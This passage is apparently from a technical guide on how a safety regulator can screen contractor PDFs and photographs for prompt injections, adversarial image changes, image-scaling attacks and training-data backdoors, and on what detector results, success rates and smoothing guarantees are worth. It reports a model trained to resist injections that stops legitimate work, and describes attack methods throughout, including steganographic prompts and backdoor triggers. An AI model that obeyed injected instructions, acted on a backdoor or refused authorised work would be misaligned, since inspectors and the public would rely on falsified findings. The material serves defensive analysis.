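Even if the regulator converts the 1,000 PDFs itself and the text its model receives matches the pages exactly, that text still includes the line on page 40 of the maintenance manual telling AI systems to record no faults. No official is likely to read that far, so the regulator needs software that checks the wording for injected instructions.

### How the software looks for injections

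The cheapest tool is a trained classifier, a small model trained on many passages labelled "injected" or "clean". It scores each new passage, and the user sets the threshold for flagging one. A lower threshold catches more injections but also flags more clean files. PromptGuard, the Meta detector that caught only about a quarter of the injected files in the CrackedPDFs test, is one such classifier. Small classifiers often take only a few paragraphs at a time, so the software should split a long manual into overlapping pieces in case a cut falls in the middle of an injection.

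Model providers run similar checks on their own services. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes "probes" that inspect tool results, such as web pages or files, and flag apparent injections before the model acts on them. The classifiers for Anthropic's browser agent also check for manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and adjust Claude's behaviour when they identify an attack. The regulator should ask whether its provider reports such alarms to customers. If not, one of the company's files could set off an alarm that never appears in the regulator's log.

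The regulator can also use a general language model as a judge, asking it whether any passage in each document addresses an AI system. The judge can quote the passage and explain its answer, which saves the reviewer time, and it handles unusual wording better than a small classifier does. But it costs more per page, and an injection can steer it too, because the judge has to read the injection to find it. The regulator should therefore give the judge no other task and no access to tools, accept answers only in a fixed format, and treat any other reply as an alarm.

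Other methods try to stop an injection from working instead of detecting it. Software can put markers around the contractor's report, or repeat the official's request after it, so that the model is less likely to confuse the contractor's words with the regulator's. Developers can also train the model to resist injections. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its models so that it could fix them before wider release. These methods require little from the regulator, but they don't flag injections, so a certificate can record only that they were in use.

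### Where an instruction begins

Every detector depends on some idea of what an injected instruction looks like, and ordinary documents are full of instructions. Manuals contain steps like "Close the valve before removing the cover," and invoices contain terms like "Pay within 30 days." An inspection report might contain the sentence "Disregard the readings on page 3, as the gauge was faulty." Like an injection, that sentence directs the reader to ignore part of the evidence, and it changes the findings. But if the inspector wrote it honestly, the regulator's model should follow it.

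*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model to resist injections can make it too suspicious. In one test, a user authorised a password change and told the model to complete it without further help. The original model retrieved the verification code and finished, but the model trained to resist injections stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training had consistently discouraged it from following injected directions in outside material and had given it much less practice in following legitimate ones. In the regulator's case, a model with the same fault might not follow a report's reference to an appendix for the test results.

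Dhouib and colleagues propose a goal for training that avoids having to define an instruction:

behaviour(defended model, injected document) = behaviour(original model, clean document)

One defense against injected instructions reduced successful attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% on one benchmark. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by one percentage point, compared with seven for an earlier method that was equally robust. The tests included only attacks that were not designed for the defended model.

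A laboratory can use this equation because it has both versions of each document. The regulator has only the version the company delivered, but it can delete a suspicious passage and run the analysis again. If three cracked valves then appear on the list, the passage was affecting the result. Deleting the inspector's note about the gauge would also change the findings, so a person still has to decide whether a passage's influence was legitimate.

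The certificate should include the written rule that the regulator needs. The rule could flag any passage that addresses an AI system or tells the reader how to carry out or report the analysis. Directions for closing a valve would then pass, the line on page 40 would raise an alarm, and a reviewer would look at the note about the gauge. The rule would miss a report that praises the maintenance team for twenty paragraphs and mentions a crack once. That report might well skew a summary, but it contains no instruction and could influence a human reader in the same way.

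### What an alarm and a pass are worth

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 PDFs contains an injection, and that a detector catches 96% of injected files and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones. In a delivery of 1,000 files, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Clean | 39.96 | 959.04 | 999 |

Like the CrackedPDFs detector, this one flags about 40 clean files for each injected file. An alarm raises the chance that a file contains an injection from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 43, so a flagged file is still probably clean. The regulator shouldn't accuse a contractor based on an alarm alone.

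A pass lowers the chance to about 1 in 24,000. Clean files pass 96% of the time and injected files 4% of the time, so a pass divides the odds of an injection by 24:

odds after a pass = odds before × (0.04 / 0.96) = odds before / 24

The 1 in 24,000 figure is for a single file, but the certificate covers the whole delivery. Among the about 959 files that pass, the expected number of missed injections is 0.04, so there is roughly a 1 in 25 chance that one got through. A certificate that gave the first figure without saying that it is per file would make the screening sound far more reliable than it is.

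The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is also a guess. If 1 in 100 files contained an injection, a file that passed would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of containing one. Injections may come in groups. A contractor who puts one in an invoice template will send it with every invoice, and a detector that misses it once will probably miss it every time.

The 40 false alarms are manageable for this regulator, since one reviewer spending ten minutes on each could check them in under seven hours. An email service that screened a million attachments a day with the same false alarm rate would have about 40,000 to check each day. Running a second detector on the flagged files would reduce the work. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, fewer than two of the regulator's 40 clean files would still be flagged, along with most of the injected ones. But the same manuals full of commands would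 probably trigger both detectors, so more false alarms would remain.

### Attackers who know the detector

A detector's catch rate is measured on a set of test injections, so it applies only to attackers who write similar ones. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences. Adaptive attackers defeated all of them, most of them more than 90% of the time.

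If the regulator's detector catches only 10% of injections written with it in mind, an injected file passes 90% of the time and a clean one 96% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of an injection from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,070, a reduction too small to be of much use. The developer can still truthfully advertise a catch rate of 96% for the same detector.

How much this matters depends on who might be attacking. A contractor who wrote an invoice two years ago couldn't have known which detector the regulator would use. A company facing a large fine could guess, since only a few are popular, and could pay a specialist to test documents against all of them. The regulator can make that harder by keeping its choice secret until the analysis is over. It also shouldn't show the company, on its upload page, which files raised an alarm, because the company could revise a file until it passed.

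The certificate must eventually name the detector and its version, or nobody could judge the result. The regulator should then expect the next company it investigates to have read it.

### How often models obey

If an injection gets past the detector, the outcome depends on whether the model follows it. Researchers report an attack success rate, which may be the share of all attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. These two rates can differ greatly for the same model.

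*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition run with several AI companies and two government institutes. Participants could write part of an email, web page or code file that an AI agent was about to process. They had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its answer to the user. The 464 participants, competing for shares of a $40,000 prize pool, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

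These rates probably overstate the risk from a single real-world attempt. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a contractor wouldn't know how the regulator had worded its request. But over repeated attempts, participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also increased roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants weren't running out of ideas when the competition ended.

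A more capable model may not be harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship, not statistically significant, between models' scores on a science test and their resistance to injection. Resistance depended more on which company made the model.

Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has since turned successful attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic reports results for 1,130 attacks in the Claude Opus 5 system card, and OpenAI reports results for 1,810 in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra.

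| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Attacks in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1,130 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% | 1,130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1,130 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | 1,130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 1,130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% | 1,810 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 1,810 |

Rates from the two sets are not directly comparable, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% on one and 27.0% on the other. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Anthropic also tested Claude without any safeguards beyond the model itself, while OpenAI's figure for Astra includes such safeguards.

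The column for 15 attempts is relevant even though the company delivers its files only once. A contractor could put differently worded injections in 15 invoices. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

The measured rate was 20.0%, which suggests that successes are concentrated in certain scenarios. Some tasks are easy to attack repeatedly, while nearly every attack on others fails, so the regulator would want to know which kind its own task is.

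Companies also run private tests, which can rank models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for injections in outside material, which succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Luna was the most resistant of the three by these figures but the least resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. VentureBeat also warns that OpenAI has reported the share of attacks a model resists, while Anthropic reports the share that succeed.

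A result for one model doesn't carry over to others in the same family either. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of injections in outside material. The following month, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported a lower figure for GPT-6 Sol. If the tests were the same, Sol failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra. A certificate should therefore quote a figure only for the exact version the regulator used.

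Google's models have improved since the competition. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. PromptArmor, a security company, describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which suggests that the model is hard to attack but not immune. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the two models' system card, these newer Claude models have again improved at resisting injections in outside material.

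None of these tests quite measures the regulator's concern, which is that its model might leave a cracked valve off a list. Most count harmful actions, such as stealing data, deleting files or making payments. One scenario in the competition was similar to the regulator's case. The agent had to check for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make it mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. But only two of the 41 scenarios relied entirely on what the agent wrote, so the overall rates are little help in judging the risk of omissions.

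### No successes in 129 scenarios

The Claude Opus 5 system card also reports that no attack succeeded when Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each and its strongest safeguards on. The Decoder covered this result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

But a result of zero is compatible with a success rate above zero. If attacks succeed in a share p of scenarios, the chance of seeing no success in 129 is (1 − p)¹²⁹. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

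(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 2.3%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 scenarios without a success. Counting all 1,290 attempts instead of the 129 scenarios would reduce the upper limit, but ten attempts in the same environment aren't ten independent tests.

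The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the model will face, but Anthropic selected the scenarios, and they all involve web browsing. The same system card reports a coding test with 200 attempts per scenario. With probes on, attackers succeeded in 0.18% of attempts on Opus 5 but broke 4 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

The perfect score is for the model combined with its safeguards, which were the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments when the model used extended reasoning and in 15 when it didn't. The regulator's service may not include the probes, and a model that only writes a list of defects takes no action for the classifier to block, so the service's risk could be closer to 11 in 129 than to zero.

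The regulator can get a more relevant figure by testing its own system. Staff could take 300 of the company's documents that each describe a known defect, add a test instruction to a copy of each, and count how often the defect disappears from the findings. If it never does, the success rate for instructions like theirs is probably below 1%. The test should use the same model version, prompt and conversion as the real analysis, and staff must keep the altered copies separate from the evidence. Staff won't learn much about adaptive attackers from the result unless their team includes someone skilled at attacking models.

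### Whether a perfect filter is possible

Adaptive attackers keep defeating detectors, and in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that rules out, in general, a detector that catches everything. They consider a filter that checks each prompt before an untrusted model receives it. The filter must reject prompts that would lead to harmful output, accept innocent ones, and run much faster than the model. If the filter were as powerful as the model, they argue, people could use it in the model's place.

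The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle conceals a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. In the original version, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses a number r. The answer to the puzzle is the remainder when a huge power of r is divided by n:

answer = r^(2^t) mod n

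Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r repeatedly, t times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't help. The sender can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings and gives 16. The sender divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. If t is large enough, the slow method takes hours, while the shortcut still takes only a moment.

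The argument then goes as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker uses the bits from step 1 to make those choices, which produces an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
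4. The filter may recover the bits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. It therefore can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

If the filter rejected such prompts, it would have to reject innocent ones at almost the same rate. The theorem holds for any program that writes a wide enough variety of innocent prompts, provided time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe. Ball and colleagues also show that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails, and they describe cases in which no efficient filter can recognise harmful output. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment.

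The theorem proves less than that conclusion suggests. It proves that there is a model that no fast filter can protect, but that model is unusual. As step 3 shows, somebody has to build it to extract bits from word choices and solve puzzles with them. An ordinary model given the same prompt would respond to the visible words. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every real filter fails, or that any particular filter fails with the model the regulator uses.

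Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later caused real damage. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will always work. For the regulator, though, the 12 defeated defences are a more immediate reason for caution, because this attack requires somebody to get a specially built model into use first, whereas the Ethereum thieves exploited contracts that people were already using.

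The main theorem also assumes that the filter runs faster than the model it protects. A company that screens billions of prompts needs a filter that takes much less computation than its model. The regulator has only 1,000 PDFs and could use a judge as powerful as the model that does the analysis, so the theorem would no longer apply. Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would make sure that such a powerful filter was itself safe. Using a judge from a different company would help, because an attacker would have to fool two models with different training.

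The version with a shared key is more worrying. If someone had secretly trained the regulator's model to respond to coded wording, a contractor could send it an instruction inside a normal-looking inspection report. Screening the text can't rule this out, because neither a detector nor a careful official would find anything wrong with the report. The regulator would have to check where the model came from and who had access to its training.

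## Testing images for adversarial perturbations

The 200 photographs contain little text to screen, but someone could alter one in a way that changes the model's answer without looking any different to officials. A camera credential would reveal a change made after capture, though few of the photographs are likely to have a credential. For the rest, the regulator can only examine the pixels it received.

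### How invisible changes add up

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, contains 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A very simple model might multiply every value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, add up the results and output "cracked" if the total is above zero. For the photograph of the cracked valve, the total is 100. If random noise moves every value up or down by 1, most of the effects cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 4. If someone instead moves each value by 1 in whichever direction lowers the total, the effects add up and the total falls by 1,505. The model then outputs "sound", although the change to the image is too small to see.

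Real models are more complicated, but they have the same weakness. The decision boundary between "cracked" and "sound" can lie very close to a photograph in a few directions that random noise almost never hits. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate such a direction. People without a copy can often calculate one from a different model because, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, an image that fools one model often fools another.

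Researchers measure the size of a change in two main ways. One is the largest change to any single value, which is one grey level in the example. The other is Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by one grey level gives a length of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. Changing a single value from 0 to 255, the largest possible change to it, gives a length of only 1. A claim that a model withstands "small" changes therefore means little without the measure and the limit.

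### Detectors and attackers who know about them

Early detectors were designed to learn some statistical trace that altered images were expected to have. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers against attackers who didn't know about the detector, knew everything about it, or knew how it worked but had no copy. Two of the detectors caught at least 98% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about them. Attacks that took them into account succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. Of the ten detectors, five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only with simple images.

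Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, later proved why good detectors are so hard to build. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels every version of a photograph within a distance ε of the original, and also accepts and correctly labels the original. Anyone could use it to build a classifier that gives the right label for every version within ε/2:

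1. Run the detector on the altered photograph. If the detector accepts it, use its label.
2. If it rejects the photograph, search all images within ε/2 of that photograph for one that it accepts. There must be one, because the original is in that range.
3. Use the label of the accepted image. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the label is correct.

The search in step 2 would take too long to be practical, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier or rule out a good detector. But nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust with more computing time, so Tramèr uses the result to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. For example, a detector that protects 90% of images against changes of up to 8 grey levels implies a classifier that protects 90% against changes of up to 4. The best classifier on the same standard test managed about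 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, and other researchers later defeated many of those detectors.

Recent detectors are designed for models that handle both images and text. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for models like CLIP, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares each image with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and scenes, and looks for an unusual pattern in the scores. It also shifts, blurs and adjusts the image slightly to see whether the scores are unstable, and this check was the most useful addition.

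The reported score is the chance that the detector rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored between 91% and 99.95% on the kind of attack it was trained on, and at least 90% on other kinds. When the attacks were designed to account for the detector, its average score fell to 79.3% on one set of images and 83.8% on another. It still beat four older methods against these attacks, but it rated the clean image as more suspicious in about one comparison in five. The tests used standard sets of small images and a model that assigns labels, whereas the regulator's model writes a list of defects.

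An attack on a vision language model can target only the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model to use in writing text. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes tests of such attacks on four open models. *VALD* (2026) presents a detector for vision language models and tests it against three published attacks in their standard form. As with the text detectors, a good result on that kind of test is little evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who has studied it.

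### Adding noise and taking a vote

A robustness guarantee avoids this contest because it is a mathematical proof that no alteration up to a stated size can change a model's answer, however clever the attacker. The most widely used method for large image models is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection it gives. For one photograph, it works like this:

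1. Software makes thousands of copies and adds fresh random noise to every value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The model labels each copy.
3. The most common label becomes the answer.
4. From the votes, the software calculates a lower limit, pA, on the winning label's true share and an upper limit, pB, on the runner-up's.

The answer is then guaranteed for every image within a Euclidean distance R of the photograph:

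R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For instance, 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.326 standard deviations above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. If σ is 0.25, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01:

R = 0.125 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 0.58

The proof works for any model because altering the photograph only moves the centre of a large cloud of noisy copies. The shorter the alteration is compared with σ, the more the old and new clouds overlap and the less the vote can change. With two possible labels, an alteration of length d can at worst reduce the winner's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If σ is 0.25, an alteration of length 0.25 would reduce a 99% share to no less than about 91%. An alteration of length 0.58 could reduce it to 50%, where the guarantee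 ends.

A length of 0.58 is very little when spread over a whole image. Divided evenly among the 150,528 values, it allows each to change by about 0.38 of a grey level. Image files normally store whole levels, so the guarantee would cover a one-level change to at most about 15% of the values. Vashagh and Razavi-Far allowed changes of up to about 10 levels per value in some attacks. At 224 by 224 pixels, that could add up to a length of more than 15, over 25 times the guaranteed distance. Many changes that an official would overlook are therefore too large for the guarantee.

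The limits pA and pB are estimated from a sample of votes, so they have a small chance of being wrong. Researchers often accept a chance of 0.1% per image. Over 200 photographs, the chance of at least one invalid guarantee could be as high as 18%. The regulator should choose a stricter figure, such as 0.005% per photograph, to keep the total below 1%.

### What the guarantee means

A guarantee of 0.58 means that any image within that distance would have received the same answer, not that the photograph is unaltered. The regulator calculates the guarantee around the image it received, which is the only one it has. If an alteration was smaller than 0.58, the original lies within the guaranteed distance and would have received the same answer. If someone painted over the crack, the original is much further away and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The doctored picture of a smooth valve might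 even get a larger R than an unaltered picture of a worn one.

The guarantee also applies only to the result of the vote. If the regulator runs the vote but then relies on what the model wrote about the clean photograph, the guarantee does not cover that text. And the guaranteed answer can still be wrong, because a model that always overlooks hairline cracks will overlook them in nearly every noisy copy.

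Tramèr points out that a guaranteed classifier can also serve as a detector. The regulator could refuse to use any photograph with an R below 0.5. This would catch any alteration shorter than 1.0 that changed a correct answer, provided the original photograph would have passed the same test. It works because an image halfway between the original and the altered version would lie within both guaranteed distances, and it can't have two different labels. But the regulator would also refuse many untouched photographs.

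Voting is easy when a model chooses from fixed labels. A model that writes freely might describe the same valve as having "a thin crack near the flange" in one answer and "a hairline fracture" in the next, and a simple count would treat these as different. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a second model to group answers that mean the same thing. The second model may make mistakes. If there are two possible meanings and it confuses them at a rate e below one half, a measured share q corresponds to a true share of:

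p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If q is 0.90 and e is 0.05, p is about 0.94. Whenever q is above one half, p is at least as large as q, so the regulator can safely use q without knowing the exact error rate. The method covers changes to the image but not to the wording of the request.

The regulator can avoid most of this by asking a closed question about each photograph, such as whether the valve is cracked, sound or impossible to judge. An open request to list every defect has too many possible answers for a vote to be useful.

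The amount of computation is a more serious obstacle. With 10,000 noisy copies each, 200 photographs would require two million answers. Seferis and colleagues argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual can be enough with little reduction in R, but the reduction is greater when nearly all the answers agree. At σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error, 10,000 unanimous answers give an R of about 0.80, while 100 give about 0.375. This regulator may be better off using 100 copies per photograph, which requires only 20,000 answers, and accepting the smaller R.

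### How many answers can be guaranteed

Researchers report guaranteed accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a guarantee that no change to the image within a stated distance would alter the label. The usual large test is ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives recent figures, including results for a method by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that passes each noisy copy of an image through a denoiser, an image-generating model that removes noise, before the classifier labels it. Sun and colleagues' own method also chooses a noise level for each image.

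| Method | Guaranteed at R = 0.5 | Guaranteed at R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing (2019) | 49% | 37% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Noise level chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% |
| LipNeXt, no random noise | – | 22.4% |

Choosing the noise for each image does worse than the fixed level at these two distances but better at 2.0, where it still guarantees 17.0% and the fixed level guarantees nothing. The denoiser method also took more than eight times as long to run as plain smoothing in a timing comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026).

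Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead build a model whose output can never change by more than its input does. If the winning label leads by a wide enough margin, no small alteration can overturn it. This guarantee is certain and requires no voting, but the model has to be built for the purpose, and its accuracy is lower. At a distance of 0.14, well below those in the table, it guarantees the label for 41.2% of ImageNet images.

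The regulator can't predict from these percentages how many of its photographs would get a guarantee. Choosing between "cracked" and "sound" is easier than choosing among 1,000 labels, but a crack is easier to lose in noise than a whole dog or bus. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, enough to hide a hairline crack, and a denoiser might restore the surface without the crack. The regulator should test the method on photographs of valves whose condition it already knows.

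### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

AI systems often shrink large photographs before passing them to the model. The simplest method of reducing a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps only about one pixel in 239. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but may give some much more weight than others. By changing the pixels that most affect the smaller image, someone can make a picture that looks ordinary at full size but turns into something else when shrunk.

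In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that image-scaling attacks worked on several Google products, including Gemini's website and Google Assistant. In one demonstration, instructions hidden in a picture caused an AI agent to send a user's calendar data to an attacker. In one of the products, the user saw the full-size picture while the model received a scaled-down copy. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87% to 91% for an automated version of the attack that adjusts the picture according to the model's replies.

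Smoothing doesn't help, because the regulator would apply it to the image the model receives. The attacker has already changed that image by then, so the vote's guarantee would cover the altered version.

The danger depends on how much the image shrinks. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated textured scenes with hidden text that a model couldn't read at 512 by 512 pixels but could read in a smaller version. Across four commercial models, this worked for 58.75% of images at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 6.85% at 224 by 224. Reading the text didn't usually lead to obeying it. In a test with two web agents, at most 4% of runs led to an action that served the attacker, compared with about 2% of baseline runs.

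Zhao and colleagues tried blurring, compressing and partly masking the images, but the attack's success rate stayed between 67% and 69%, compared with 68% without any filter. Their own check, ScaleGuard, makes nine smaller versions of each image, using three sizes and three shrinking methods, and rejects the image if text appears in the small versions but not in the large one. It cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% against an attacker who had studied the check. It raised no false alarms on 70 untouched images, but with a sample that small, the true false alarm rate could still be about 4%, or eight of the 200 photographs.

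Trail of Bits advises against shrinking images at all, and recommends always showing users exactly what the model receives. More simply, the regulator can shrink the photographs itself, to a size that its provider won't reduce further, and save the copies for staff to check instead of the originals. Checking 200 photographs at 20 seconds each would take just over an hour. Where shrinking might hide a small crack, the software can cut the photograph into full-resolution tiles instead.

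### Words inside the picture

The employee who tapes a notice beside the valve doesn't need to alter any file. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which text designed to match its surroundings in style and position still misled models after being printed and photographed again. The words don't have to be an instruction. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) cites research in which words laid over a picture misled CLIP about what the picture showed, so a tag reading "passed" might influence the verdict on a valve.

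A notice is far too large a change for a guarantee to cover. If it fills 1,000 pixels and changes each of their values by 100 grey levels, the change has a length of about 21, compared with an R of 0.58. The notice is also part of the scene, so the guarantee has no clean original to protect.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested such attacks by asking the model to follow the instructions in the image. That is a sensible way to study the effect of font size or blurring, but the regulator would not ask its model to do this, so the published success rates can't show how often that model would obey a notice.

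Staff run OCR on every photograph and apply the same written rule to the extracted text as they do for the PDFs. Gauges, warning signs and makers' plates will produce plenty of harmless text. If a tag looks doubtful, staff can cover it in a copy of the photograph and see whether the model's answer changes, as with a suspicious passage in a PDF. They still have to judge whether the tag is a genuine inspection record.

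Software may miss some of the words. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that image-text models read only one of two layers of text when people can read both. The official who looks through the shrunken photographs should therefore also note any writing and compare it with the OCR results.

### Checking the 200 photographs

Unlike a service that handles millions of images, the regulator can have an engineer judge all 200 photographs, which takes about ten hours at three minutes each. An adversarial perturbation is meant to look harmless to a person, so it shouldn't affect the engineer's verdict. The engineer should answer the same closed question as the model, without seeing the model's answers, and should examine both the original photographs and the versions the model received.

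Staff then examine every photograph on which the two disagree. They can ask the company for the original camera file, run a detector, and rerun the model on slightly shifted or cropped copies. If the model labels the delivered file "sound" but most of the copies "cracked", the photograph deserves a closer look, although borderline images can produce the same result without tampering. Consistent labels don't rule out tampering, since some attacks are designed to survive cropping.

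Smoothing is worth doing for the few photographs that could decide the case, especially if the engineer can't tell whether a mark is a crack or a scratch. For each of these, the regulator should record the answer, R, σ, the number of copies, the accepted chance of error and the image size. The size is needed because the same R allows a smaller change per value in a larger image.

Some disagreements will remain after all these checks. If the engineer sees a crack, the model keeps classifying the image as "sound", and the camera's original file gives the same result, the photograph is probably not the problem. The model may be bad at recognising cracks, or somebody may have tampered with its training or with the library of past inspections it uses for comparison.

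## Vouching for training data and reference collections

Either kind of tampering would have happened before the company delivered anything. Suppose somebody had trained the regulator's model to class any valve with a small blue sticker beside it as sound. A genuine photograph of a cracked valve and a sticker would still pass the hash, credential and text checks. Researchers call such a hidden rule a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. The model performs normally on photographs without the trigger, so a high score on an accuracy test is little evidence against a backdoor. The engineer who judges all 200 photographs might notice the wrong answers, but nobody checks the model's reading of all 1,000 PDFs that way.

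The poisoned data could be in any of three places: the web text on which the developer trained the model, the smaller set of inspection records on which somebody may have fine-tuned it (trained it further), or the library of past inspections that the regulator's system searches whenever it judges a valve. The regulator can examine its own library, but for the web text it has to rely on what the developer recorded and is willing to disclose.

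### 250 poisoned documents

Anyone can publish a web page, and developers collect billions of them for training data. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

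The backdoor never worked reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

A certificate that gives only a percentage can therefore be misleading. If 99.99% of that model's 260 billion tokens came from vetted sources, the remaining 26 million would still be about 62 times the number of tokens in the 250 documents.

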